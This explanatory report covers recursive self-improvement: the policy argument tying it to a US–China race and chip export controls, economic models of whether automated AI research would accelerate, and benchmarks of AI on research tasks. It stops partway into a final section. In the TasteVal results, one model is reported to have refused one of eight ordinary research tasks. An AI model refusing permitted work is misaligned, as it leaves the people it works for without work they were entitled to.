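# Recursive self-improvement by 2027 or 2028 as an argument for racing and for chip export controls

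## What recursive self-improvement is, and how it becomes a reason to race

Recursive self-improvement is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to build better AI, which then helps to build the next generation. It comes in degrees, and AI companies have for years used their own systems to write code and tune how chips run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 AI wrote most of the code inside the companies that build it. Some companies, researchers and officials expect AI to take over most AI research by 2027 or 2028, which they think will sharply accelerate progress. Many of them conclude that the United States has to reach that point well ahead of China, and that it should withhold advanced chips from China to make sure it does.

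By December 2026 this forecast was central to American arguments over chip sales to China. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, describes two camps. One includes Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and many advocates of a hard line on Chinese technology. This camp thinks the United States has months or a few years to turn its advantage in computing power into a decisive lead. The best-known member of the other camp is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. He regards self-improvement as a normal step in AI development, and his camp warns that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner.

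Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that prompt government action could widen the gap to between 12 and 24 months by 2028, when the company expects AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies. The paper argues that a company with more computing power can run more experiments and so find more improvements in method. As AI systems take over the experiments, they use those improvements to build their own successors, so an advantage in chips grows into an advantage in ideas. Anthropic still objects to the word "race", because a race has a finish line and the company expects this contest to have none.

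Huang answered this kind of reasoning on a podcast in September 2026, as 林 (2026) reported in *黄仁勋播客现场突然接到特朗普电话，怒斥AI末日论纯属瞎编*. He called recursive self-improvement a glamorous name for a set of ordinary engineering methods, including training on machine-generated data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He said a laboratory still has to test a model before selling it, whatever it does internally. He also denied that the inventor of a technology wins the contest over it. Maxwell and Ampère were Europeans, he said, but the United States came out ahead in the industrial revolution by putting such discoveries to use.

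Much of the other camp's case still holds after these replies. Gains from ordinary methods can still compound, and a test before release does little to limit how fast a company improves the models it keeps for its own researchers. Huang's point about use is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them more cheaply abroad. Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, and Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that the AI companies behind the controls want protection from competitors.

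### Four things under one name

People disagree partly because they use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from AI giving a little help with research to AI working with complete autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet". Three months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The two statements are compatible, because Amodei meant the partial kind. It helps to distinguish four terms.

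- Automation of AI research: AI does the engineering and research tasks that staff of AI companies used to do. This is a statement about who does the work, and it leaves open how fast progress is.
- Full recursive self-improvement: AI designs and trains its own successors without human work.
- Self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress speeds up through its own feedback, with no growth in human staff or computing power.
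- Intelligence explosion: an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in this sense, but some economists use it more strictly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) keeps the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Certain equations behave this way, but Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects real machines to.

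Even complete automation need not lead to an explosion. Suppose a company takes six months to produce each generation of its model, with three months of staff work followed by a three-month training run, a realistic length for the largest runs according to Chan and colleagues. If AI could do all of the staff's work in an afternoon, the company would have full recursive self-improvement, but each generation would still take about three months to train on its chips. If each generation improved on the last by as much as before, progress would run at twice its old speed without accelerating further.

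For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of models would have to bring a bigger gain than the last or take less time to train. Companies can attempt both by improving one model repeatedly after its main training run and by looking for more efficient training methods, though Chan and colleagues find it unclear how far either would go. Whether progress keeps accelerating also depends heavily on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the feedback may weaken when people, data or computing power run short, so even a self-sustaining acceleration can stop short of an explosion.

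### From Good's machine to the companies' research programmes

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues dispute that last step, for the reasons the training-run example illustrates. Computer scientists including Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000 expressed Good's idea in differential equations, but few people read their work. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of advanced AI, who used it in 2001 and 2008 and may have coined it.

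AI companies have since begun researching recursive self-improvement themselves. In December 2025 OpenAI described it as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic's in-house institute put the topic on its research agenda and its co-founder Jack Clark gave odds of more than 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

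*When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro, followed in June and described three possible futures. In the mildest, the trend stalls and the world absorbs the AI it already has. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results, so progress is limited by how fast people can do their part. Anthropic had already run into this limit when its engineers could no longer review code as fast as AI wrote it. In the most extreme, AI builds its successors without human help. Favaro and Clark thought the world was probably heading for the second future. By September Amodei was more alarmed. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation.

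The version of the idea now circulating starts with a less capable machine than Good's, which far surpassed any human. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, begin with systems that match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's. They estimate that a single leading company already has the computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. This workforce would improve the software it runs on, which would make it larger, more skilled and able to improve the software again. Software matters most here because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, while new chip factories and data centres take years to build.

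### Compute and export controls

Favaro and Clark write that if AI did all the research, the pace of progress would depend on how much compute it had and how quickly it found more efficient methods. Companies use compute, the computing power of AI chips, to train models, run them for customers and carry out experiments. It is also the input that a government can most easily withhold, because a handful of firms in the United States and allied countries design and manufacture the best chips, while ideas and people cross borders. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

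Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. The restriction on machines is meant to stop Chinese firms from producing substitutes. Washington has since tightened some rules and relaxed others, for instance by licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. For four years, a Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could legally rent remote access to one in a data centre abroad. Anthropic's *2028* cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models this way in Southeast Asia. According to Rhodium Group, a November 2026 rule ended this access. Smugglers still break the controls, and distillation gets around them without any transfer of chips. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities.

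### The argument for racing

Spelled out in full, the argument that leads from self-improvement to a race has five premises.

1. AI will do most AI research by 2027 or 2028.
2. This will sharply accelerate progress in AI.
3. The front-runner will gain a large and lasting lead.
4. The rival is close behind and pursuing the same goal.
5. Racing, or withholding chips, secures the lead at acceptable risk.

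Each of these needs its own kind of evidence. To estimate the date of automation, researchers can use experiments that give AI systems real research tasks, the companies' records of who does what, and surveys and forecasts. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Whether progress then accelerates depends on quantities that economists estimate, such as how much an improvement in models raises research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback was still too weak to sustain an acceleration but was getting stronger.

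The claim about a lasting lead has had the least scrutiny relative to how much the argument depends on it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) wins the contest. Fast progress could make this true, because a six-month gap between two companies would then mean a much larger difference in capability than it does when progress is slow. Ord expects this widening to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues add that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. But even a wide gap may not last if the follower can copy the leader, so judging the claim requires looking at models of races and at how quickly followers have caught up in the past.

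China's position depends on how far behind its best models are and whether its government and companies are trying to automate AI research at all. Judging the final premise requires evidence on how export controls affect Chinese compute, what drawbacks they have, and how competition changes the care that developers take. Anthropic itself warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models with fewer safety checks, which is partly why it wants a long lead.

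The third and fourth premises are in some tension. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier with far less compute, which suggests that leads in AI are hard to keep. Anthropic argues that they did it through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, all of which the United States could shut off. If that is right, their past success is weak evidence about how long a well-guarded lead would last. But a 12-to-24-month lead looks much less likely if Chinese researchers owe their position mostly to their own skill, or if distillation proves impossible to stop.

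The argument also requires all five premises to hold. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, would have to give all five together a chance of only about one third. That might be enough to justify action if the stakes are very high, and there are other reasons to restrict chips, such as their military uses.

One can consistently accept the first two premises and reject the rest. Someone might expect a rapid acceleration but think that its benefits will spread to other countries within months, that China is after something else, or that a race is the most likely way to lose control of the technology. Ord counts the widening gap between leader and follower as one reason not to pursue recursive self-improvement. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, starts from the same prospect of AI building AI and concludes that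 the United States should accelerate.

Someone can also support one of the two policies in the fifth premise without the other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement while keeping the export controls. Rhodium Group explains that these fit together because the United States can accept slowing itself down only if China slows down too. Huang, by contrast, opposes tighter controls, plays down the idea of runaway self-improvement, and wants the industry to develop AI "as fast as we can", as CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* reported in September 2026.

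## Economic models of AI research that speeds itself up

AI progress can keep accelerating after AI research is automated only if the growing AI workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists have long studied this problem in other industries, and several have now applied their equations to AI. Their models are the main theoretical evidence on the second premise of the argument for racing, that automation would sharply accelerate progress.

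The economic models link quantities called elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If a laboratory that hires 1% more researchers makes 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so if 1% better software makes AI models 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.3% to research output, then 1% better software adds 0.6% to research output.

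### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues start with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In their version it describes the growth of software efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the compute it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. If better methods halve the compute needed, A doubles. By one simple measure, the training it takes to match OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Leaving out a constant, the equation is:

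yearly improvement in A = (research effort)^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is below 1, progress less than doubles because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort stays constant and β is zero, A grows by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the percentage shrinks as A rises. Economists have found β well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so firms needed ever more researchers to keep growth steady.

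Cunningham and colleagues then let AI do some of the research. Better software makes models more capable, and more capable models find further improvements in software. A rise in A therefore makes new ideas harder to find, as before, but also provides better AI researchers to look for them. If a 1% rise in A raises the yearly improvement by more than 1% after both effects are counted, the percentage growth rate keeps rising as A rises, even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips. If the yearly improvement rises by exactly 1%, the growth rate stays constant, and if it rises by less, the growth rate falls.

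With some rearranging, the condition becomes a product of three elasticities:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

The return to research, λ divided by β, is high when researchers work well in parallel and ideas stay easy to find. The other two factors describe how much research benefits from better models and how much models benefit from better software. A strong factor can make up for a weak one, but if any of the three falls to nearly zero, the loop stops working.

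### Returns to research effort

The first factor, which most of the literature calls r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. In the simplest models, AI does all the research, and research effort is proportional to software efficiency because software that needs half the compute lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The other two factors then multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

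Suppose r is 1.5 and researchers lose nothing by working in parallel. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research effort but also makes ideas about 1.6 times as hard to find. Progress therefore becomes about 1.26 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes just over three and the third about two and a half. After ten doublings, which take about 17 months in total, the software is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start and progress is about ten times as fast.

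If r is 0.7, ideas become about 2.7 times as hard to find with each doubling, and the doubled workforce can't fully make up for that. Each doubling therefore takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, and only about three happen in the same 17 months.

Chan and colleagues take their values for r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of research effort with the growth of efficiency in three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, but the ranges for the other two subfields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, both include values at which progress would fade. Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates and calculated that progress would be ten times faster about 17 months after full automation.

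One of the averages behind that calculation, a λ of 1.40, looks odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers much more than doubles their output. Most versions of the model rule this out because they assume that crowding wastes effort. With the same r but λ set to 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the odd value is more a reason to doubt the data than to doubt the conclusion.

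Other estimates vary more widely. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A table in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists that study's range as 1 to 4 and an estimate of 0.83 from the history of computer chess.

Ho and Whitfill themselves call the data and assumptions in this debate shakier than most people realise. They measured research effort by counting the people who published in a subfield, which misses work in neighbouring fields and may count many people who contributed little. The estimates also come from years when compute grew very quickly, so some of the gains they attribute to researchers probably came from having more chips. That would make r too high for a period when the number of chips stays fixed. But most estimates leave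 out improvements that companies make after a model's main training run, which would make r too low. Chan and colleagues add that economists tested such equations on industries that grew by a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold at the speeds of an intelligence explosion.

### How strong the feedback is today

The examples so far assume that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the three factors for the present, when people still do much of it. They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. They estimated from past models that the third factor is about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

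The product exceeds 1 only if the remaining factor exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point of capability has to make research more than about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

To estimate how much each point adds to productivity, Cunningham and colleagues went back to February 2025, when Anthropic's best model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8 and studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain in their productivity. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9% per point. A gain of roughly tenfold would have met the threshold.

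Both percentages are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, and an engineer who works four times as fast does not make research as a whole four times as fast, so the true figure for this period is probably below 9%. The threshold depends on the return to research, which they assumed to be 1. If it were 1.9, like Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the feedback would already be strong enough. The two studies define research effort differently, so one cannot simply substitute 1.9 for 1, but whether the feedback is strong enough clearly depends on the return to research, which nobody has measured well.

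The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from little use to a great deal of use. If the first eight points made research 1.5 times as productive and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the later points would have added about 13% each. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to keep rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The calibration is therefore decent evidence that the loop did not sustain itself up to early 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

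### Compute for experiments

AI research takes experiments as well as thought. If a company automates its researchers but has no more chips, the automated researchers may spend their time waiting for computing power. Extra thought can replace some experiments, because a researcher with more time can choose the most promising idea and design a better test of it. But the test may still have to be large to reveal anything about large models.

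Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labor can replace compute. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly firms switch between inputs when relative prices change. If σ is above 1, a growing AI workforce can keep raising output on the same chips, and r > 1 is enough for acceleration. If σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling set by compute. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if ideas got easier to find over time, and in that case a fixed human staff could produce an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible that ideas would get easier to find.

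When σ is 1, the outcome depends on each input's share of research effort. Suppose compute accounts for two thirds and thought for one third. A return of 1.5 on the two together then means a return of only 0.5 on thought alone, so progress fades.

Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the firms used far more of it per employee. This produced an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which implies that labor and computing readily substitute for each other. They then repeated the calculation assuming that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. This gave an estimate of −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable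 from zero, which would mean that labor cannot replace experiments at all.

Both results assume that every firm's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much compute each firm used for research, so they based this ratio on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not undermine the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

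The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. More efficient software does not resolve it, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for frontier models by the same proportion. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from small experiments, and an AI workforce could presumably improve those predictions, but small experiments may become less informative as frontier models grow.

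### Gains that appear only at scale

Past progress in software may also have depended on growing compute. Researchers estimated in 2024 that better methods had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the source of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without particular inventions. Most of the inventions cut the compute needed by less than half, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain.

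Two changes improved efficiency more at larger scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older text-processing design, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data. When extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

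This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), thousands of times fewer than the largest commercial models. But if the pattern holds, AI researchers limited to a fixed stock of chips would have far fewer improvements to find than past progress suggests. Cunningham and colleagues agree that progress has been greater at large scales, and give an extreme example in which capability stops rising once software has advanced ahead of the available compute.

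They also reply that compute was growing throughout this period, so researchers had little reason to look for anything but methods that work well at scale. An AI workforce with a fixed supply of chips would have different incentives and might find methods that suit small training runs. University laboratories, which have few chips, already work this way to some extent. Nobody has yet tested how far such a search could go.

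The more the two compute bottlenecks limit progress, the less likely an explosion becomes, but the more each country's progress depends on its chips. This complicates the argument for racing, because someone who doubts the explosion on these grounds has more reason to think that chips matter.

The number of chips also may not stay fixed for long. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI better again. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the software loop and could push their combined effect over the threshold. It is slower than the software loop because companies have to build data centres first.

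### Tasks that resist automation

A related limit, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, is that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI does 90% of research instantly and people do the other 10% at their old pace, research goes ten times as fast. If AI does 99% instantly, research goes a hundred times as fast.

Tadepalli built this limit into a model of AI research that separates two kinds of progress combined in r. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Doing a task better counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task. The usual models treat them as interchangeable for research as a whole, which implies that enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in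 the field.

AI has to both become cheaper to run and take on new tasks. If it only becomes cheaper, the tasks still done by humans limit the pace of research. If it only takes on new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work and the AI workforce does not grow. The slower kind of progress sets the overall pace, and each kind has its own return, which has to exceed 1.

The remaining human work limits the gain from AI less when more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If tasks cannot substitute for one another and AI does 90% of them, Tadepalli's equation gives the tenfold limit of Amdahl's law. With the moderate substitution that Tadepalli takes as a baseline, the equation allows more than a 300-fold gain if AI labour is unlimited.

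Tadepalli estimated the return on capability from time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. These have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli inferred from the spread of task lengths in the test that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, and credited 46% of the growth to better software. The resulting return is 3.45. The return on efficiency, estimated mainly from how quickly the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen, is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

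Both figures are uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that the ranges only span the published estimates, so this is not a 49% chance of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, which is a more robust result. Knowing efficiency's growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the calculation.

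The capability estimate is more doubtful than its size suggests. If each doubling of the time horizon automated 60% of the remaining human work, five doublings would automate 99% of it, which would take less than two years at the recent rate. This holds only if research tasks are hard for AI because they are long, and if research resembles the tasks in the test. Tadepalli acknowledges two other limits of the model. It leaves out compute for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It also cannot describe full automation, the case many forecasters have in mind, because some human work always remains in the model.

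### Spurts and narrow skills

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI helps with some parts of building a model more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts. Suppose that training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that stage may accelerate for a while, but even cutting its compute to zero would only halve the total. Some methods can also yield only limited gains. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

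A shortage of data may also limit an acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Companies increasingly train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts and learns from those that succeed. This method also suits much of AI research, but it suits biology less because the feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

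AI could get rapidly better at improving AI without getting much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capability, which feeds back into AI research, from broad capability, which determines what AI does for the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capability. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with breakthroughs in mathematics or computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields. A narrow system might still discover something that improves broad capability, such as a method for learning new skills from very few examples.

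This possibility weakens the link between the second premise and the third. A company's AI research could be accelerating in a self-sustaining way, by the economists' definition, and still have little effect on manufacturing or warfare, at least for a time.

### The shapes that growth could take

In the example with r at 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 19 months. Ord attributes this absurd result to the assumption that improvement is continuous, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, each new model takes months to design, train and test, a period Ord calls the generation time.

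In Solomonoff's 1985 model, the generation time shrinks to zero. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the chips they run on. Working twice as fast, they take one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after that, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. If training or testing always takes some minimum time, growth stays finite at every date, however large the gain from each generation.

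Growth could still be very fast. The growth rate can keep rising without limit but never become infinite, which is faster than steady exponential growth but slower than growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. This case is unusual in the standard equations, but once Ord allows for generation time, it becomes the normal result when feedback is strong enough to make the growth rate rise.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a speed limit from the same delay. In its model, improvement amplifies itself only if a "reproduction number", the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder, exceeds 1. This condition resembles that of Cunningham and colleagues. If the number is 2 and a new model takes six months to develop, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months. More researchers or more chips bring growth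 closer to this limit, but only a shorter development cycle or stronger feedback raises it.

Ord thinks it plausible that progress would start at the steady pace of human research and accelerate only while AI was taking over the work from people, as the generation time fell. Once the generation time reached its minimum, progress would continue at a new and much higher steady rate, then level off as it approached some limit of the hardware, the data or the type of model.

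The new steady rate of progress could matter more than the acceleration. If AI sped up progress tenfold, each year would bring what people alone would achieve in a decade, and Ord counts that as dangerous even if the speed never rises again. A loop that fails every condition in this literature could still pass through a period of rapid progress, as long as AI does research faster than people before diminishing returns slow it down.

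### Conditions without dates

The models show what must be true for acceleration to sustain itself, and therefore what to measure. Companies could help a great deal by publishing how quickly their software efficiency grows and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing whether compute is a bottleneck by randomly varying how much labour and compute teams receive. A much cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

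Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion unless one assumes a particular form for the equation, because weak returns at one stage can give way to strong ones later. Whether progress looks steady or exponential also depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in rating points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, and a measure of general capability can be just as ambiguous.

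Fast progress does not by itself show that the threshold has been crossed. Burtsev points out that adding chips and staff can produce rapid growth even when feedback is weak, while growth from strong feedback may at first be too slow to notice. Companies that learn from one another can also cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone, so measurements inside a single company may miss the crossing.

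None of the equations contains a calendar date. The 17 months in the worked example start on the day AI takes over all the research, and the model takes that day as given, whether that is in 2027 or 2035.

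## Experiments that test AI on AI research

Researchers have given AI real tasks from AI research and compared its results with people's to judge how soon it could take over that work. AI has beaten skilled people by a wide margin on some of these tasks and failed badly on others. It has done best where people had already chosen the question and a computer could score the answer.

Most of the tests use AI agents, models that run code and use other tools over many steps. Early tests covered engineering. CORE-Bench, for example, gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and requires it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between strong models. Newer tests cover more of a researcher's job.

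### Making code run faster

Anthropic repeats one test with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

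Real training runs will not speed up 52-fold. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A 52-fold speedup means the starting code wasted about 98% of its running time, and the code that companies use for their largest models presumably wastes far less. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. The comparison with humans is weaker because Anthropic doesn't estimate what a person could achieve in a week.

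### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick good problems, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design and interpret experiments on problems that people had chosen. They wrote eight new tasks, including selecting training data and protecting a model against hostile prompts, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers.

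The model being tested only describes experiments. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. This prevents programming skill from being mistaken for research skill. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. The experts were first paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. They then worked under the same limits as the models, with the same AI programmer but no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn measured the models against the best attempt.

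The main measure is how much chip time a model needs to match a given result. If the best expert needs 20 hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, and its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The comparison is strict because it sets a model's average run against the best human run. But results differed enormously between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, so the 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

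Jaffe and Sherburn also found that Opus 5.0 became more efficient when it thought for longer. Making it keep thinking while experiments ran raised its efficiency by another 38%, though the 95% range includes no gain. This is some of the first direct evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could only infer from companies' spending. However, the tasks fit on one chip, and the dispute is about experiments near the scale of the largest models.

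The efficiency of leading models, meaning how quickly they reach a given standard, doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two rates can differ because the last improvements on a task usually take the longest, so a model that ends up slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score in half the time.

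Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to classify 540 final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. It found none in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs either. The human experts didn't invent anything either, which weakens this as evidence against AI. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a method. Tasks of this length may leave little room for invention.

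The strongest experts began by repeating an experiment to see how much its result varied by chance, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had no good way to tell a real gain from a lucky one.

Anthropic tested less clearly defined choices, using its researchers' own sessions with Claude from early 2026. It found 129 moments at which a researcher with an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, had taken a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each to suggest the next step. Another instance of Claude, which had access to how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time. The figure for Mythos Preview,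 in April 2026, was 64%.

The selection favours the models, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it includes only moments when the researcher went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a model succeeded 64% of the time when researchers went wrong and 20% of the time when their next move was strong, its suggestions would win more than half the time overall only if researchers went wrong at over two thirds of moments. Nobody carried out the suggestions, so the judge also had to guess at their results. The test is decent evidence that a model can offer a stuck researcher a useful second opinion, but poor evidence that it could replace the researcher.

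Models have also done worse than people at judging proposals for whole projects. For *TASTE*, a benchmark separate from TasteVal, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 77% that Baig and colleagues estimate for a human researcher. But *TASTE* scored models by agreement with experts and did not test which proposals worked, so a model with unusual but sound judgement would score badly.

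### Whole projects with a measurable goal

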